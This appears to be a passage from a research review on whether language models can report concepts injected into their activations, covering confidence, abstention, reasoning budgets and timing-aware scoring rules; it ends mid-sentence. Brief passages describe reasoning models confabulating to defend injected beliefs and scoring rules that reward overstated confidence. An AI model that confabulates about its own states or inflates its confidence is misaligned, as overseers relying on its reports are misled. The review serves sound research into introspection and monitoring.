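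The researchers ran a series of tests:

1. They pushed the activations at the line break towards high or low confidence, and the later rating moved the same way. Pushing the activations just before the answer, or one token after the line break, had no effect.
2. They scrambled the answer, which made the rating collapse. Restoring the original activations at the line break brought it partly back.
3. They swapped the activations at the line break between questions. A confident answer that received activations from an unconfident one got a lower rating, although its text hadn't changed.
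4. They stopped the model from looking back at particular tokens. Where the rating was due, blocking the question and answer made little difference. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, roughly twice as many as in a control test.

The model seems to assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result just after it, and read it out when asked. The assessment reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, whereas the activations at the line break explained 38%. The partial effects suggest that there are other routes too, and with a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect.

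Models' confidence also tends to be more accurate after they answer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence before and after they answered. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on maths problems, the chance that a right answer was given higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 after. The improvements were mostly smaller on other subjects.

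Kale also trained a simple predictor that used activations from before the answer to estimate the model's confidence after it, and this recovered much of the improvement in calibration. So a model that judges its answers more accurately after giving them may partly be using information it already had. For the rest, it has to answer before it can detect an error.

### Taking an answer back without replacing it

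In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B could use such information to correct itself. They showed the model its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each one was correct, and then let it answer again. It rejected only 2% of its right answers but endorsed 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

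For a self-report, withdrawing an answer may be better than replacing it. Per 100 questions, the model rejected about 8 wrong answers and 1.5 right ones, so around 84% of its rejections were justified. But when it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. By the payoff rule, the model should offer a replacement only if the threshold is below about one third. With equal reward and penalty, it should withdraw the answer without replacing it.

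The activations just after the answer contained more information than the model used. Among wrong answers, a probe on these activations predicted almost perfectly which ones the model would reject, scoring 0.958 where 0.5 is chance. It also did somewhat better than chance (0.614) at predicting which replacements would be right. The model's stated confidence did not predict this.

It isn't clear whether this would work for injected concepts. With a trivia question, the model can check its answer against what it knows. But "apple" is a plausible answer to "What is the thought about?", so the model could reject it only by comparing it with the injected concept. If the model has no access to that concept, seeing its own answer won't help.

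### Whether models act on their confidence

Models seem to use confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, first without and then with the option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the difficulty of the question did. The model behaved as if it needed to be about 77% confident to answer.

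To test whether confidence causes abstention, researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end. The model answered almost three times as many questions, yet its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. They built the steering vector from the gap between the model's confidence in an answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the vector may partly encode the choice to abstain.

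GPT-4o's caution also lowered its score from 27.4 points per 100 questions to 16.6, with one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each wrong one. Its right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% and its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%, and it abstained on the rest. Abstaining would have raised its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer had been more than about 1.5 times the reward for a right one. The prompt had encouraged abstention by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option.

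A model can learn to follow different thresholds, but not easily. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train this produced much the same behaviour at every threshold. The paper's own method trains a model to adjust its decision to the threshold in the prompt.

### Defending the first answer

Once a name is in the text, the model also tends to keep it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer. It changed 32.5% of its answers when they hid its first choice, but only 13.1% when they left it visible. With the first choice visible and no new advice, it never changed its answer.

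Hiding the first name might therefore make a second report more independent, but it would also remove the text that the model assesses after answering. One compromise is to show the name as someone else's suggestion. In the trivia study, Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't written, although this may be because its own mistakes are the ones it finds most plausible.

Asking "Are you sure?" is riskier. The latitude study also found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them, so a challenge could make a model abandon a right name as readily as a wrong one. Researchers who test whether a model will take back a name should challenge right and wrong names equally often, with the same wording. They should also hide the injected concept from the questioner, so that the questioner can't hint at the answer.

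## Deliberation budgets: whether more time delays the decision

A model that names a concept too soon tends to stick with it, so it may be better to give the model more time before it has to name anything. A deliberation budget is the amount of computation or reasoning text that a model may use before it must answer. What the model can do with the extra time depends on what fills it:

| What fills the time | New computation | Can the model read its own words? |
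|---|---|---|
| Tokens without content, such as dots | More positions to work at in parallel | No |
| Written reasoning | More steps in sequence, since each pass can build on the word the last one produced | Yes |
| Extra passes through the same layers | More steps in sequence at each position | No |

Dots and words differ because of how a transformer moves information. At each position, a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but not what higher layers computed there. A row of dots therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but the longest chain of steps from question to answer is still a single pass through the layers. When the model writes a word, that word goes back in at the first layer, and the next pass can start from it. This has a drawback for self-reports, because the word may be a clue to the injected concept.

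### Dots and pauses

*Think before you speak* (2023) introduced the term "pause token". The researchers inserted the token at random places in the training text but didn't train the model to predict it. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that this helped consistently only when the pauses were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Early results with dots were also discouraging. In 2023, researchers replaced a commercial model's written reasoning with dots and found no benefit, and in 2024, small transformers learned to use dots only with training tailored to the task.

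Some larger models now benefit from dots without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave models short chains of equations and made them answer without written reasoning. Putting dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. Counting sequences also raised accuracy, but dots placed before the question didn't.

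The models did part of the calculation at the dots. The researchers could read intermediate results there with the logit lens. They also replaced the stored keys and values at the dots with those from a different problem. In a task with one fact and one addition, this moved the other problem's answer from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Dots are attractive for self-reports because they add computation without adding clues. But not every model can use them. Qwen 3 480B gained four percentage points on one task and nothing on addition. Qwen3-235B, the model in which Lederman and Mahowald found that right names come later than wrong ones, is a smaller member of the same family, so if dots didn't help it name concepts, the reason might be that it can't use dots, which would have nothing to do with introspection.

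Galashov and colleagues let the model decide how long to wait. Their "don't know" token resembles the abstention token [IDK], but it means "not yet", and the model gets another pause each time it uses it. Let $d_i$ be the probability that the model asks for more time at step $i$, and $t_i$ the probability it gives the right token if it answers there. With at most $M$ steps and no cost for waiting, training minimises

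$$-\log\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Pr(S=i)\,t_i,\qquad \Pr(S=i)=(1-d_i)\prod_{j<i}d_j$$

where $S$ is the step at which the model answers, and $d_M=0$ because it must answer by the last one.

Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly would be 10%, 20% and 60% at three successive steps. A model that answers at once is right 10% of the time. One that asks for more time with 90% probability at each of the first two steps is right about 51% of the time, so training favours waiting. If the chance were 10% at every step, waiting would not change the model's accuracy.

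On ordinary text, this method lowered Gemma 3 4B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.67 to 10.13. Standard pause training lowered it to 10.36. No published study seems to have applied the method to injected concepts, but it would suit them well, because a small penalty for waiting would train the model to trigger pauses before naming a concept only if they made the name more accurate.

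### Setting the length of written reasoning

Budget forcing is a way for software to control how long a model reasons. *VERS* (2026) describes the version used in a model called s1, in which the software either ends the reasoning early or appends "Wait" to keep it going.

A higher limit on reasoning tokens can help a lot on maths problems. In *ThinkBit* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B solved 74.2% of problems when it had to answer after about 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 90.0% after about 16,000. But one compressed version of the model peaked at 36.6% with about 4,000 tokens and fell to 28.8% with about 16,000.

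Asking for a certain length in the prompt controls length much less reliably than cutting the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was about the same at every requested length. An experiment that only asked a model to think for longer might therefore hardly vary the delay.

More reasoning can also change which answer a model prefers without making it more accurate. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models what a speaker means by sentences like "Some boys play". Most listeners infer that not all of them do. Compared with no reasoning, a budget of 128 tokens raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose this "not all" reading by 37.2 percentage points, while a budget of 1,024 tokens lowered it by 21.8 points. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at different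 points, models often favoured the "not all" reading early on and the strictly logical reading, "at least some", later.

So some decisions can still change during reasoning, unlike decisions to refuse a request, which Ri and colleagues found were mostly settled within the first fifth of the reasoning. But more time could also lead a model to abandon a correct self-report. It might start to report an injected thought, then reason that language models don't have thoughts. A study that tested only one budget could miss this effect.

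### Extra passes through the same layers

A looped transformer runs its layers several times before it produces each token. This gives it more sequential steps without adding text to read, so it is well suited to testing whether time alone has an effect.

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, tested this with the Ouro models, which have up to 2.6 billion parameters. They injected 50 concepts and varied the total number of loops, from one to eight, and the loop in which they injected them. With more loops, the models tended to detect injections better, mainly those made close to the final loop. The models got better at naming a concept only when the researchers injected it in the final loop.

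Concepts were easier to name when they were injected in a later loop, although fewer loops came after the injection. If the extra processing helped a model identify the concept, early injections should have been easier to name. One reason for the result may be that an injection in the final loop is closest to the output, where it pushes the model most directly towards a word. Later loops may also erase what an earlier one contained.

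Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found evidence of such erasure in Ouro-2.6B, which normally runs four loops. They swapped one concept for another while the model worked on a question. The answer changed to match the new concept in 38% of trials when they kept the swap in place through loops 2 to 4, compared with 21% when they made it only in loop 2. When the loop-2 swap failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of that loop and 44th by the end of loop 4, with the original answer back in first place. Each loop seems to recompute the content from the text, which doesn't mention the new concept.

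Wang and Reid also compared how well three models could report an injected concept. Ouro ranked the right word first 31% of the time. Huginn, which runs a small block of layers 16 times, didn't rank any of 97 concepts in its top 100. Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model without loops, didn't either, and its best rank was 173rd. Ouro is the only one of the three whose training required a usable output at the end of every loop, so this kind of training may matter more than the number of passes.

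The evidence for that is weak, because the models also differ in size, design and training data. Ouro's result may also be partly due to steering, since Wang and Reid's method continues its interventions into the last loop. A version of Ouro with extra training on written reasoning scored the same 31%, so there is no sign that this training improves access to injected concepts.

### When right and wrong names appear

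The main evidence that right names take longer comes from Lederman and Mahowald, who ran Qwen3-235B with thinking mode off. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the reply. Right names appeared after about 15 words when the researchers injected at layer 20 and after about 43 words when they injected at layer 35. These words were all in the visible answer, and the injection continued throughout. The researchers also didn't control when the model gave a name, so replies with late names may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to waiting.

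Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model says "apple" early unless the steering is strong enough to overcome that default, which takes time. Their experiment that stopped the injection before the reply is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because correct names became much rarer mainly with injections at layer 50 and above. The difference wasn't statistically significant at layers 20 to 40, and the timing experiment used layers 20 to 35. So continued steering may not have produced the correct names at the layers where they came late. But the timing experiment didn't include the shorter injection, so nobody knows whether the delay would remain without continued steering.

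The LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that steering does supply the name, which the post calls concept leakage. In one test of 14 open models, the author injected a concept and asked whether the model detected a thought about a particular word, such as "oceans". The concept either matched the word or was very different. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concept matched. But the author measured only the first token of the answer, so the test shows what the models could do with no delay. Repeating it after a delay would show whether they can use the content later.

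Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, left reasoning on and stopped the injection before the reply. The models' reasoning elaborated on the planted topic and didn't identify it as foreign. No published study seems to have asked a model to detect and name an injected thought with and without written reasoning, keeping everything else the same.

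### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

For ordinary questions, there is more evidence about what early commitment costs. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, studied two models with 32 billion parameters. They cut each piece of reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer several times from each one. The share of those answers that match the model's final answer gives a confidence curve:

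$$c=(c_0,c_1,\dots,c_{10})$$

They then calculated the rank correlation between the model's confidence and the position of the cut. This is 1 if confidence rises at every cut and near 0 if it shows no trend. They called the model's confidence premature if the correlation was below 0.4.

Another AI model, o3-mini, checked the reasoning for flaws such as ignored evidence or a final answer that contradicted the argument before it:

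| Test | Flaws per sample, premature confidence | Flaws per sample, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The link between premature confidence and flawed reasoning is strong on CSQA but modest elsewhere, where answers with premature confidence have 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws as the others. On CSQA the link also holds among right answers, so it isn't only due to wrong answers having bad reasoning. Using a slightly higher cut-off, 12.5% of right answers with premature confidence had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the other right answers.

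The rank correlation is a rough measure of early commitment because it tracks whether confidence rises and ignores how high it starts. A curve that climbs steadily from 92% to 99% would count as gradual, although the model had nearly decided at the start. One that fluctuates around 30% until the last cut could count as premature. A second measure, which responds to how much confidence rises, put more than 87% of the samples in the same group as the rank correlation did. But it also ignores the overall level, so it can't distinguish consistently high confidence from consistently low confidence.

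Forcing a model to write more did not make it reason well. Gai and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given numbers. At some points in training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When told to write out its thinking, this version solved 59% of 100 puzzles, and its reasoning contained 169 flaws. A version that normally wrote out its reasoning solved 98%, with 2 flaws. These were different versions of the model, so the gap doesn't measure the instruction's effect. But it shows that writing a long passage before the answer doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

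### A penalty for being sure too soon

Gai and colleagues then trained models to become confident more gradually. They started from reinforcement learning in which each reply gets an advantage $A$ according to how its reward compares with that of other replies to the same problem. They cut every reply at six points, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten answers at each. In this version, $c_k$ is the share of those answers that are correct, whatever the model's final answer was. The new advantage is

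$$\tilde A=A-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_k c_k,\qquad w=(0.5,\;0.3,\;0.1,\;-0.1,\;-0.3,\;-0.5)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Being right at an early cut lowers the advantage, and being right at a late cut raises it. With $\eta=1$, some invented curves work out like this:

| Correct answers at the six cuts | Change in advantage |
|---|---|
| 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | +0.70 |
| 100% at every cut | 0 |
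| 0% at every cut | 0 |
| 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20%, 0% | −0.70 |

A model that answers correctly from the start isn't penalised outright, but it misses the bonus for reaching the right answer gradually. Settling on a wrong answer from the start scores zero, the same as switching between wrong answers. So this formula wouldn't specifically discourage a model from saying "apple" at every cut; only the ordinary reward for correct answers would.

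The gains were largest on hard puzzles. On a difficult version of Countdown, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 61.1%, and the share of replies with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. Gains on science questions were 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points. On the AIME maths competition, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, a gain of only two problems out of 30.

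### Whether the decision moves or only its signs

Training of this kind could make a model decide later, or it could make the model's text reveal the decision later. At the 0% cut, the model hasn't written anything, so all its replies to a problem have the same chance of being right, and that part of the score can't favour one reply over another except by chance. Training can therefore favour replies whose text leads to the answer gradually, but it can't directly reward a reply for starting undecided.

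The accuracy gains are the best evidence that more than the text's appearance changed. Gai and colleagues also applied the adjustment only to replies that were already right, so wrong ones got no credit for partial progress. Accuracy on the hard puzzles still rose by 24 percentage points. Merely learning to hide an early decision would not be expected to improve accuracy that much.

The paper's own measure of premature confidence is less convincing. It averages the weighted sum in the formula, and lower values mean more gradual confidence. On the hard puzzles, it fell from −0.018 to −0.298. But a reply that is wrong at every cut contributes zero, so a model that fails most puzzles will score close to zero even if it never commits early. Part of the fall therefore reflects the higher accuracy. The easier puzzles are a fairer comparison because accuracy hardly changed, and the measure still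 fell on them, from −0.276 to −0.444. But it is hard to say whether the model decided later or just wrote out more steps first.

To find out, researchers could test, before and after this training, whether a probe can predict the model's answer before it writes the first word, and whether changing a step halfway through the reasoning changes that answer. If the probe worked as well after training as before, and changing the step didn't change the answer, the training would have delayed only the signs of the decision.

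A harder problem with using the method for self-reports is that the formula requires the correct answer, and researchers seldom know a model's true internal state unless they planted it. They could use the model's final answer instead, as in the eleven-point measure, but that would reward a model for arriving gradually at "apple".

Training on injected concepts would solve this, but the formula would still reward the wrong behaviour. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained can name a concept almost immediately, which is ideal for a self-report because the model has had no chance to read clues in its own text. The formula would give these models no bonus, but would give one to a model that wrote about tides, then waves, then named "ocean", because each clue makes the right answer easier to guess. For self-reports, it would be better to reward accuracy and give no bonus for being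 slow.

### An experiment that assigns the delay at random

The experiment described earlier, with log-odds after every token, would show whether a name can still change. Whether waiting makes names more accurate needs a different design, in which the researchers choose the delay:

1. They inject a concept while the model reads the prompt and stop before the reply. Qwen3-235B at layers 20 to 40 would be a good start, because stopping the injection there didn't significantly reduce mentions of the right concept. Half of the trials have no injection.
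2. After fixing the concept, layer and strength, the software picks a condition at random: no delay, a row of dots, or written reasoning about the question. It also picks a length for the delay, such as 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens.
3. When the time is up, the software ends the delay and asks for an answer. The model says whether it detects an injection, then chooses from a shuffled list of concepts that includes "none of these". In some trials, it names the concept freely instead.
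4. The researchers copy each piece of written reasoning into a run without an injection and ask the same questions. This shows how much a reader could work out from the text alone.

All three conditions should use the same template, with a reasoning block that is empty or filled with either dots or text. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), some models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with an empty reasoning block than with thinking switched off, even though neither setting produced any reasoning. Comparing written reasoning with thinking switched off would mix that difference with the effect of the delay.

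Researchers can save computation by testing several reasoning lengths in a single run. *ThinkJev* (2026) copies the model's stored state at each checkpoint and asks the copy for an answer while the original continues reasoning.

For each condition, the measure of naming is

$$N=P(\text{names } c \mid c \text{ injected})-P(\text{names } c \mid \text{another concept injected})$$

averaged over concepts. The second term removes credit for default guesses. Every trial has to count, including those in which the model denies an injection or writes nonsense. If researchers left these out, a delay that made the model deny the harder injections would seem to improve its naming. They would report false positives separately for each condition.

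The possible results point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Naming is the same in all three conditions | The model has no content it can use, or its answer is already fixed |
| Dots improve naming | The content was there, and the model needed more computation to use it |
| Only written reasoning helps, and the run without an injection does just as well | The model reads clues in its own text |
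| Only written reasoning helps, and the run without an injection does worse | The model combines its reasoning with a stored trace of the concept |
| Either delay makes naming worse | The trace fades, or the model talks itself out of the right answer |

If dots do nothing, the model may be unable to use them. The researchers should therefore test whether dots help it solve chains of equations like those in *Reading Between the Dots*, and choose a different model if they don't. They also need a model that is known to retain an injected concept for a while. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned to detect a concept injected at a single token and report it several tokens later. If even that model did worse after a delay, the delay would probably be damaging the trace.

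The experiment is feasible. At layer 35, Qwen3-235B named about 6% of concepts correctly. Researchers would need about 720 injected trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. That is fewer than the 821 concepts that Lederman and Mahowald already used. Testing every length separately would take several times as many trials.

Repeating some trials with the injection left on during the delay would also be useful. If waiting improved naming only in those trials, the later correct names would result from continued steering, and a longer deliberation budget would not help a model that has to report something that happened before it began to write.

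## How to score a report when its timing matters

The obvious way to score self-reports is to count how many replies end with the right name. Take three invented replies to an injection of "algorithms":

| Reply | By word 12 | By word 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Names "apple" | Takes it back and names "algorithms" |
| Direct | Names "algorithms" | Keeps that name |
| Gradual | Mentions sorting and step-by-step procedures, but gives no name | Names "algorithms" |

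The direct, corrected and gradual replies all end with the right concept, so scoring only the endings gives 100% accuracy and treats the three alike. But someone who had to act after reading twenty words of the corrected reply would have acted on a wrong name. A reader of the gradual reply could have guessed the concept before the model named it, so the model may also have inferred it from its own text. Only the direct reply is good evidence that the model can report the concept from its internal state.

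### Lindsey's order rule

Lindsey's scoring deals with part of this problem. He had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies and told it to count a reply only if the model claims to notice an injected thought before or while naming the concept. The grader accepts "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept. It rejects the "amphitheaters" reply and any reply whose first word is the concept.

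The rule exists because once the word is in the text, the model can infer an injection from its own odd sentence. The rule removes every detection that could have come about this way, but it may also remove some genuine ones, because a model could register the injection internally and still mention the word first. Recording the order is more informative than discarding these replies. Lederman and Mahowald do this, with separate labels for replies in which the model reports an injection first, mentions the concept first, or does both at once.

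The rule is a much better safeguard for the claim of detection than for the name. A reply that claims a detection, hints at the concept and then names it will pass, even if anyone could have guessed the name from the hints. Lindsey's grading instructions also don't cover a model that detects a thought, names "apple" and then switches to "algorithms", so the grader has to decide whether that counts.

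The rule also doesn't account for when the model names the concept, so naming it at word 5 counts the same as naming it at word 60. Lindsey sampled only 100 tokens of each reply, so his success rate is in effect accuracy at a 100-token deadline. A model that would have named the concept at token 120 counts as a failure.

### Right, wrong and missing names at each token

A timing curve shows what has happened by each point in the reply. Let $z_i(t)$ be the status of trial $i$ after $t$ tokens, judged by the latest name that the model has given and not taken back. Over $n$ trials, the share with a right name is

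$$R(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[z_i(t)=\text{right}]$$

$W(t)$ and $N(t)$ are the shares with a wrong name and with no name, so

$$R(t)+W(t)+N(t)=1$$

For the three invented replies, each share is one third at word 20, and $R$ reaches 1 by word 40.

The curves can show whether late right names are corrections. If $W$ falls as $R$ rises, the model is probably replacing wrong names with right ones. If $W$ stays flat and $N$ falls, the late right names probably come from replies that hadn't named anything yet. Average positions can't distinguish these cases. They also leave out every reply without a name, so a model that names 2% of concepts at word 5 looks faster than one that names 60% at word 43.

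To tell the direct reply from the gradual one, researchers can give another language model the text that came before the name and ask it to guess the concept. This check is similar to the run without an injection in the delay experiment. If the second model usually fails, the first was probably using something that isn't in the text.

### Accuracy at a deadline

Sometimes a report is useful only if it arrives by a certain moment, for example when a monitoring system has to decide whether to stop a model before its next action. Accuracy at a deadline of $D$ tokens is one point on the timing curve:

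$$A(D)=R(D)$$

Accuracy at the deadline is easy to understand, but it counts a wrong name and a missing name as the same failure. It also doesn't show why one method scores higher than another.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) studied that problem on multiple-choice questions. They stopped models at fixed points in their reasoning. If a model had already finished, they used the answer it gave. Otherwise, they recorded which option it favoured.

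Of several instructions tried on Qwen3-14B, one that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning typically shortened the reasoning by 12% to 17%, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy at any deadline. Another asked the model to be concise and prioritize an early usable answer. On 500 questions from the MMLU-Pro test, this raised accuracy after 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, since the share of runs that had finished with a right answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 percentage points in pairs of runs where neither had finished, so the instruction changed the unfinished reasoning as well. After 2,048 tokens, the gain was only 1.0 point and could have been chance.

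The two gpt-oss models have a built-in setting for reasoning effort. After 512 tokens, low or medium effort beat high effort by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Most of this advantage came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't. When both were still reasoning, the differences were small and went in both directions. High effort could be more accurate when the researchers let it finish, so the best setting depends on the deadline.

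A self-report that does well at a deadline could owe its success to the same two causes. The model might have usable content sooner, or it might just write the name sooner. To separate them, researchers should report three figures at each deadline:

- how often the model has given the right name of its own accord
- how often it gives the right name when the software stops it and asks
- how two methods compare on trials where neither has produced a name yet

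The last comparison can mislead because it excludes trials once the model has finished. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on a graduate-level science test were still going, and the questions in those runs are unlikely to be typical.

### A price for each word

Another approach is to reward right names, penalise wrong ones and subtract a cost for waiting. If $r$ is 1 for a right name, −1 for a wrong name and 0 for no name, and the reply gives its name at word $T$, the score is

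$$U=r-cT$$

where $c$ is the cost per word. Here is an invented example with two models that always name something. The word positions resemble those in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, but the success rates are made up:

- Model A names a concept at word 12 and is right 30% of the time.
- Model B names a concept at word 43 and is right 60% of the time.

Their expected scores are

$$U_A=0.3-0.7-12c=-0.4-12c$$

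$$U_B=0.6-0.4-43c=0.2-43c$$

B beats A when $c$ is below about 0.019 ($0.6>31c$). But a model can also stay silent, which scores 0 if it decides to do so at once. B beats silence only when $c$ is below about 0.0047 ($0.2>43c$).

| Cost per word | Model A | Model B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | +0.20 | Model B |
| 0.002 | −0.42 | +0.11 | Model B |
| 0.01 | −0.52 | −0.23 | Silence |
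| 0.03 | −0.76 | −1.09 | Silence |

With a penalty of 0.0047 per word, a delay of about 215 words cancels the credit for a correct name. With a penalty of 0.019, a delay of about 52 words does. Between these two penalties, B is better than A but silence is better than both, so someone who compared only A and B would choose B when they should use neither.

Accuracy at a deadline gives a different ranking. At word 20, A has the right name in 30% of trials and B in none, so A ranks higher. But A has a wrong name in the other 70%, and if a wrong name loses as many points as a right one gains, A never scores better than silence, even with no penalty for waiting.

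Choosing $c$ is the difficult part of using this measure. A researcher studying introspection offline might set it near zero, but a monitor that holds up other software while waiting for a report would need a higher value. Since the choice can determine which model scores highest, it is better to publish scores for a range of values of $c$ and say where the ranking changes.

### Probabilities at fixed checkpoints

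A model may lean towards one concept long before it names it. To measure this, researchers choose $K$ checkpoints in advance, such as after 0, 16, 64 and 256 words. At each checkpoint, they ask a copy of the model for probabilities over a fixed list of concepts, plus "something else" and "nothing injected".

The Brier score compares these probabilities with the truth. If $p_{k,j}$ is the probability given to option $j$ at checkpoint $k$, and $o_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, the average score is

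$$B=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j}(p_{k,j}-o_j)^2$$

Lower is better. To see why this rewards honesty, take one option that the model believes has a chance $q$ of being right, and suppose that it states $p$ instead. Its expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the model's report, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. So the model scores best when its report matches its belief. Such a score is called proper. Every checkpoint counts toward the score regardless of what the model reports, so exaggerating at one checkpoint can't improve the score at another.

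Researchers who care more about early accuracy can give the early checkpoints more weight. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) points out that a proper score stays proper when multiplied by a positive number that depends only on time.

If a score gives a bonus for reaching a confidence threshold early, a model can earn it by overstating its confidence. Suppose a model believes that "algorithms" has a 40% chance of being right, and the bonus goes to any model that reports at least 80% by the first checkpoint. For that one option, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 40% and 0.40 for reporting 80%. Averaged over four checkpoints, the exaggeration adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, so any larger bonus outweighs it. A model that isn't trained on the score won't plan this way, but researchers who use the score to choose between prompts or models will tend to pick the overconfident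 ones.

Paying the bonus only for right answers doesn't solve the problem. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, analyse forecasts of events with no set date, such as volcanic eruptions. Forecasters often receive their score as soon as the event happens, and people value earlier rewards more. An early event therefore carries extra weight, and it pays to overstate its probability. They found strong evidence of this behaviour in data from a real forecasting tournament. For a Brier score that multiplies the penalty by $w$ when the answer turns out to be right, their result becomes

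$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

If these cases count double, a model that is 40% sure does best by stating 57%.

The model also shouldn't be able to skip checkpoints. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions, even when they know the exact probability. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%. A model that could skip the early checkpoints would improve its average in the same way, and its reports would be missing when premature commitment is most likely.

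Log loss, another common proper score, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and it can rank models differently from the Brier score. In Carlon and colleagues' study, the finished lower-effort answers had better Brier scores than the unfinished high-effort ones in seven of eight comparisons, but the high-effort answers had better log loss in all eight. Finished runs with a wrong answer often gave the right option almost no probability, and because log loss has no upper limit, those runs dominated the average. The same would happen with a model that is certain of "apple". The Brier score better reflects the typical trial, while log loss is more useful when confident errors are the main concern.

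A model that knows nothing about its internal state can report honestly and score fairly well by stating how often each concept comes up, so its score alone isn't evidence of introspection. Researchers should therefore compare the score of the model they are testing with the score those base rates would get, and with the score of a reader who has only the text.

### Quiz questions with one clue at a time

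Other fields have had to score answers that can come too early or too late. In the quiz game Quizbowl, a moderator reads clues that go from hard to easy, and players interrupt when they think they know the answer. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. Counting only those points, answering is better than staying silent if the chance of being right is above one third.

*Quizbowl* (2019) scores computer players by how often they would beat a person to the answer. At each position $j$ in question $q$, a right guess earns credit equal to $\pi(j)$, roughly the share of human players who haven't yet answered correctly:

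$$\text{EW}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_q\sum_j \mathbf{1}[g(q,j)=a(q)]\,\pi(j)$$

Here $g$ is the guess, $a$ is the answer, and $|\mathcal Q|$ is the number of pairs of questions and positions. The basic version gives credit to a player who is right, then wrong, then right again. A stable version gives credit only from the point where every guess stays right. For self-reports, the stable version would give a model no credit for "algorithms" if it later switched to "apple".

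*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) also scores models' confidence in this setting. In 93 live matches with 17 human teams and three language models, the models were overconfident early in the questions, when they had few clues. The score multiplies a model's confidence by 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and gives more weight to clues at which few human teams have answered correctly.

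That score isn't proper. If a model has a chance $q$ of being right and states confidence $p$, its expected score is proportional to $(2q-1)p$, so a model that is 51% sure would do best by claiming 100%. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) similarly warns that a linear score rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of the outcomes they think most likely.

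The weighting could still be useful for self-reports if readers of the transcript took the place of the human teams. Let $h_i$ be the share of these readers who can name the concept in trial $i$ from the text before the model's name. The score would be

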